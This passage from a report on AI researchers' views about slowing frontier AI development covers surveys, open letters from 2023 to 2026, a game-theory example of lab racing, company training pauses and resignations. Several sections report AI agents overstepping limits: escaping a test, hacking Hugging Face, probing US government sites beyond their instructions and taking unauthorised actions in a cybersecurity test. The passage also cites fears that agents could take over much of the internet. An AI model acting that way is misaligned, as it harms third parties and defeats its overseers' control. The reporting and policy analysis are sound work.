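Company researchers were more worried, but they still disagreed about restrictions. Interviewees were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a system crossed them. A former frontier researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". One frontier researcher thought checking compliance would be "a nightmare", and another thought a limit set now might look silly later and block useful progress.

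Transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research, had more support. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all participants favoured such measures, but in their detailed results only five clearly preferred them to fixed limits. Reports would also address the secrecy that many participants expected. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and four expected a public release. The most common reason given for secrecy was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews, while security and the spread of dangerous abilities came up in six.

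These interviews are better evidence of how people reason than of how many agree. Field and colleagues found ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and the other 15 through papers and workshops on related subjects. Typical academics have probably thought about the question less than these participants, so the gap between companies and universities may be wider than the interviews suggest. Views inside the companies have become more public since the interviews. By signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement dated July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies have asked for tools to make a coordinated slowdown possible.

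### Openness in peer review

Researchers' views on their own conferences help explain which limits on openness they accept. For *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, Rao, Payan and colleagues (2025) surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers of ICLR 2025 from 26 August to 7 September 2025. ICLR's program chairs sent the survey link to everyone on their lists. Of the 4,102 people who began the survey, 2,385 finished it.

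Respondents chose between closed, partly open and fully open policies. 33% wanted conferences to publish the reviews of every paper, and 56% wanted them to publish the reviews of accepted papers and let rejected authors choose. Only 27% wanted conferences to publish all rejected manuscripts, although all respondents had taken part in ICLR, which already does so.

About 30% of respondents said they sometimes avoided submitting to fully open conferences. Their main objection, given by 235 of the 411 who explained why, was that later reviewers would be prejudiced against a paper if they knew another conference had rejected it. So openness can itself be a constraint that researchers try to avoid.

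About 72% believed that publishing rejected manuscripts with the authors' names could deter people from submitting careless AI-generated papers. At least 45% of respondents therefore saw this benefit but did not choose the policy. They may have been protecting their own chances, or thought it unfair to expose honest authors in order to deter careless ones.

### From answers to actions

Survey answers can be poor predictors of what researchers will do. Far fewer reviewers asked for ICML's ban on AI in reviewing than the conference's earlier survey had suggested, perhaps because approving of a rule in a survey requires nothing of the respondent.

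Zhang and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents on some characteristics and saw no worrying bias overall. Respondents were more likely to work at universities (80% compared with 68%) and to be doctoral students (33% compared with 20%), and they had fewer citations. Senior researchers, who have more say over what a laboratory publishes, were underrepresented. But non-respondents' opinions of pre-publication review are unknown, and the 223 people who supported it were only 7% of those invited.

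The share of researchers who wanted safety research to have more priority rose from 47% in 2016 to 68% in 2019, but the two surveys described safety research differently. The 2016 survey defined it as work mainly aimed at reducing risk and not at improving AI's capabilities. The 2019 survey described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Hardly anyone would oppose that, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from a change in opinion rather than the change in wording.

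Questions about specific sacrifices are more informative. Zhang and colleagues asked 306 people about research on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and fire at targets on their own. About three quarters opposed such research, and they were then asked what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Of all 306 people, 55% said they would avoid the project, 45% would sign a petition and 25% would criticise the decision publicly under their own names.

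In the same question, 31% said they would "resign or threaten to resign". The figure fell to 11% for surveillance tools and 2% for military logistics, so researchers were not ticking every form of protest regardless of the use. But threatening to resign is a much smaller step than resigning, and because the survey combined the two, we don't know how many people expected to leave.

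## Calls by researchers to slow AI development

Since 2023, AI researchers have signed three widely publicised appeals to slow or stop the most advanced AI work. Signing required very little of most of them, so their later actions and those of their employers are better evidence of what they will do to slow the work. No large laboratory announced a pause in response to the first appeal. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training for a few weeks, but only after their models had taken harmful actions nobody had asked for.

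| Appeal | Request | Addressed to | Prominent signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Stop training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refused | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Nobody by name | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak |
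| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Support the development of tools for slowing automated AI research | The US government | Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki, Shengjia Zhao |

The 2026 signatories worked at the leading companies and made a much milder request than the signatories of 2023 and 2025, most of whom worked elsewhere and asked those companies to give something up.

### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first appeal on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and that governments would impose if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried* that the appeal gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months.

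Anyone could sign the letter online, and in the first days pranksters added the names of people who had not signed. One was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed the letter. A few researchers at DeepMind signed, but the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

Researchers objected to the letter for different reasons. It cited work by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues on the dangers of large language models, but they thought the letter distracted people from harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose how they built their systems. LeCun and Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. Ng added that only governments could enforce a pause, and that letting them halt a technology they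 did not understand would set a terrible precedent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little.

Supporters could reply to LeCun and Ng that a pause would affect only the largest models, which a few companies were building, and leave most research alone. That reply does not address Ng's point about enforcement, which many signatories shared. The objection from Gebru and colleagues applies more to the letter's wording than to its signatories. Struckman and Kupiec found that most of the signatories they heard from did not expect an apocalypse. Many worried about misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power, which are close to the harms Gebru and colleagues wanted people to discuss.

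### Why people signed it

Struckman and Kupiec wrote their study for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed 143 early signatories, mostly the first hundred with public addresses and others connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews.

Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause, and some did not even think it was the right request. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory had not read the whole letter. But they all believed that AI development was moving too fast and saw the letter as a way to say so in public. Some hoped to reach regulators. Alan Winfield thought that regulators would make a difference, though a thousand signatures would not.

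Others hoped to help the developers themselves. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought companies were unlikely to pause, partly because they did not trust their rivals to do the same. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". For example, a manager who wants another month of testing can cite public concern to avoid seeming timid.

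About a quarter of the people Struckman and Kupiec contacted took part, and signatories who had lost interest or regretted signing were probably less likely to reply. Even so, the interviews are a good reason not to treat every one of the 50,000 signatures as a vote for a six-month pause. They also make it unfair to accuse signatories of hypocrisy for continuing their own research. Few signatories trained models large enough for the pause to cover, and none had promised anything about their own work.

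### What the laboratories did in 2023

No major laboratory announced a pause. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, so OpenAI was probably following its own schedule. Google announced in May that it was training its next large model, Gemini.

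Musk launched an AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter. Its first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4, so training it did not break the terms of the pause. But xAI added another competitor to the race that the signatories had complained about.

A laboratory may also have slowed down without saying so. Reiner thought that companies had, but admitted that it was impossible to know.

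Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now wants a slowdown but still thinks the 2023 proposal "made little sense". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Studying them for that purpose would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This objection is reasonable against a pause meant for technical safety research, but less convincing against one meant for writing laws and setting up inspections. Those also take years, and the 2026 signatories said the world still lacked them.

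### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published a second appeal on 22 October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

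Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed alongside politicians, religious leaders and celebrities. The number of signatories eventually passed 100,000. The heads of the leading AI companies again did not sign, which is unsurprising, since several of them had named superintelligence as a goal.

The 2025 signatories asked for more than those of 2023, because a conditional prohibition could last for decades. But their statement was easier to agree with for anyone not trying to build superintelligence. It set no measurable limit, so a laboratory could keep training larger models and say that none was superintelligent yet. No such prohibition has become law in the United States.

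### *Pacing the Frontier*

People at the AI companies published the third appeal on 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked another company. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Automated AI development" means AI research done by AI systems.

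The signatories asked for the ability to pause or slow AI development later, not for a pause or slowdown now (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In that respect they were more cautious than the majority of AI researchers surveyed that November, who favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

The number of signatories has grown from 1,134 on the first day to 1,386. Amodei signed with his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Other signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. These people can influence what their companies train, which few of the 2023 signatories could.

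Nobody appears to have published the share of each company's staff who signed. That share would be hard to interpret for Google and Meta, because most of their employees do not work on frontier models.

Signing the appeal was fairly safe for most signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours, so their employees who signed were agreeing with their employers. Meta declined to comment, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), but its employees could at least see that the company's chief scientist had signed.

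John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. The signatories could do this without waiting for anyone else, so it would be a harder test of their commitment.

### Why companies that want to slow down may not

The 2026 signatories said that competition kept each company from slowing down alone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield had analysed this problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI. Careful development takes time and money, and a company that spends both may lose the advantage of being first, so companies may all rush even if they would all like to be more careful.

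In an invented example of how this can happen, two companies, Alder and Birch, are the only ones training frontier models, and each can either slow down or race. The numbers are the value of each outcome to them over the next ten months, including both profit and the risk of a disaster.

| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows | Alder 6, Birch 6 | Alder 1, Birch 8 |
| Alder races | Alder 8, Birch 1 | Alder 3, Birch 3 |

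Both companies would rather slow down together and get 6 each than race each other and get 3 each. But Alder does better by racing whatever Birch does. If Birch slows down, Alder gets 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If Birch races, Alder gets 3 by racing and 1 by slowing down. Birch faces the same choice, so both race and get 3 each.

A promise to slow down does not help if neither company can check it. Suppose that inspectors can tell within a month whether a company is racing, and that Alder and Birch each agree to slow down for as long as the other does. Slowing down together is worth 0.6 a month to each, or 6 over ten months. If Birch cheats, it gets 0.8 in the first month, while Alder is still going slowly, and 0.3 in each of the other nine, because Alder has started racing again. Its total is then only 3.5. If the inspectors needed eight months to notice, Birch would get 7 by cheating,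 more than the 6 it would get by keeping the agreement.

The agreement also works better without a known end date. If both companies knew it would end after ten months, Birch could cheat in the last month, when Alder would have no time to respond. Alder might expect this and cheat in the ninth month, and the same reasoning could lead them to cheat as early as the first.

A government could solve the problem more directly by fining companies that race. With a fine worth 3, racing would bring Alder 5 if Birch slowed down and nothing if Birch raced, so Alder would do better by slowing down in both cases. But the government would still need inspectors to know which companies to fine.

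Askell and colleagues say companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if nobody does. It also helps if a company that cooperates alone loses little, and if one that cheats gains little. They recommend opening up AI development to oversight, correcting misconceptions about it, working together on research problems and rewarding companies that follow safety standards.

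They acknowledge that their analysis assumes some advantage in being first. In some industries later companies do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also warn against treating companies as interested only in profit, partly because people who expect this of their rivals may start to behave that way themselves.

Besides money, a company may race because it believes it is safer than its rivals. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gave the example of a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it reaches very advanced AI first, and only 60% if someone else does. To that company, stopping alone would look like a bad bet. But every company can believe it is safer than its rivals, and they can't all be right.

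### Amodei's proposals and the other companies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing AI development. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could behave. He feared that a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

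He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access, like that of employees, to check safety practices and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, even though compliance would be hard to verify.

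Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators could do the job of the inspectors in the example, though they would have to work at every major company. Letting them in also burdens a company much less than slowing down would. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

The four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed with Amodei, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Musk was the only one of the four who had signed the 2023 call for a pause.

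On 30 November Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and let the government block training or releases. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global agreement to keep humans in control.

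Anthropic has adopted a shorter waiting period on its own than Amodei would accept if every company had to wait. His proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which is less than a quarter of the proposed minimum. In the two-company example, Alder would not have slowed down alone at all, but real companies can choose delays short enough to do them little harm, and some of the people who run them care about the risk.

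### Washington and the charge of regulatory capture

The US government has mostly declined to act on these requests. In September President Trump told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

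Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competition. Audits and risk assessments cost about the same whether a company has a million customers or a hundred. Sacks argued that big laboratories with one family of models could afford this, while businesses that adapt many small models for their own use could not.

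The argument is strong against rules that would apply to every model, but much weaker against rules for the few companies that spend billions on training, because a start-up that adapts someone else's model could be exempt. The line is hard to draw, though, because some safety advocates also worry about small models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards.

By contrast, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as a supporter of regulation who did not want the industry to police itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. If everyone slows down equally, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing would spare companies from "sacrificing commercial advantage". This is why companies can accept the plan, but it also means we can learn little from their support about how much they would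 sacrifice for safety.

### Training that companies stopped

OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that it had paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. About two weeks later, Anthropic said it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. One of its models, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test.

Some people in the industry saw these pauses as a direct result of *Pacing the Frontier*, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). But the incidents alone seem enough to explain the pauses, because both companies had traced the problem partly to their training methods and had an obvious reason to fix it before continuing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable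 pacing across the frontier" instead of case-by-case decisions.

On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. On 25 September, it stopped training for the second time in three months, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

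Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. This decision is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to work that includes alignment. Delaying training is a stronger measure than withholding a finished model, because a company can still use a withheld model for its own research.

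Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Even if all progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the new speed, the company would advance nearly 1.8 times as far in a year as it had before. Progress would not stop, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving existing models.

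Another LessWrong commenter asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing". Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to use its computing power for later stages of their training. If so, the announcement would be closer to gaming than to substantive compliance. Outsiders can't tell from an essay, but the embedded evaluators could probably find out by comparing the new schedule with earlier plans. Investors did not seem worried about the cost. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

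Anthropic once pledged to halt development if it could not control the risks, but it removed the pledge from its charter, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Amodei still writes that the company would stop if it no longer believed that it could build AI safely, but nobody outside the company can enforce that.

### Resignations and refusals

Managers decided on all these pauses. A researcher who wants to slow down but lacks that authority can do little more than argue, refuse the work or leave.

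Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September. He had worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He thought people at Anthropic understood the danger but were racing rivals because they trusted none of them to be as careful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. Coxon left a well-paid job when it was especially valuable, although we don't know how much money he lost by leaving.

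Two senior colleagues publicly supported parts of his account and stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Criticising an employer by name carries some risk, so their posts are stronger evidence of conviction than a signature on a letter the employer has endorsed. Staying is also consistent with their views, since both work on making the models safer.

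One resignation does not noticeably slow a company with thousands of employees, but it can attract attention. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe how public interest surged after Coxon's post and how the company heads' calls for a slowdown then increased it further. Amodei's essay appeared within days, but it cites events from throughout the summer, so he may well have started it before the post.

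Some earlier departures carried a clearer personal risk. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly, and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He believed that refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later said that it would not take them. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI the same year, complaining that it had put products ahead of safety. Within weeks he joined Anthropic, which he thought took the risks more seriously, though his work there still helps a frontier developer compete. He later signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

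Such cases are rare compared with the 1,386 signatures, and with the 31% of researchers who said in a 2019 survey that they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons. Researchers could also keep their jobs but refuse particular tasks, such as training a new model before outside evaluators have examined the last one. No such refusal seems to have become public, but a manager who quietly gave an unwilling researcher other work would have little reason to announce it.
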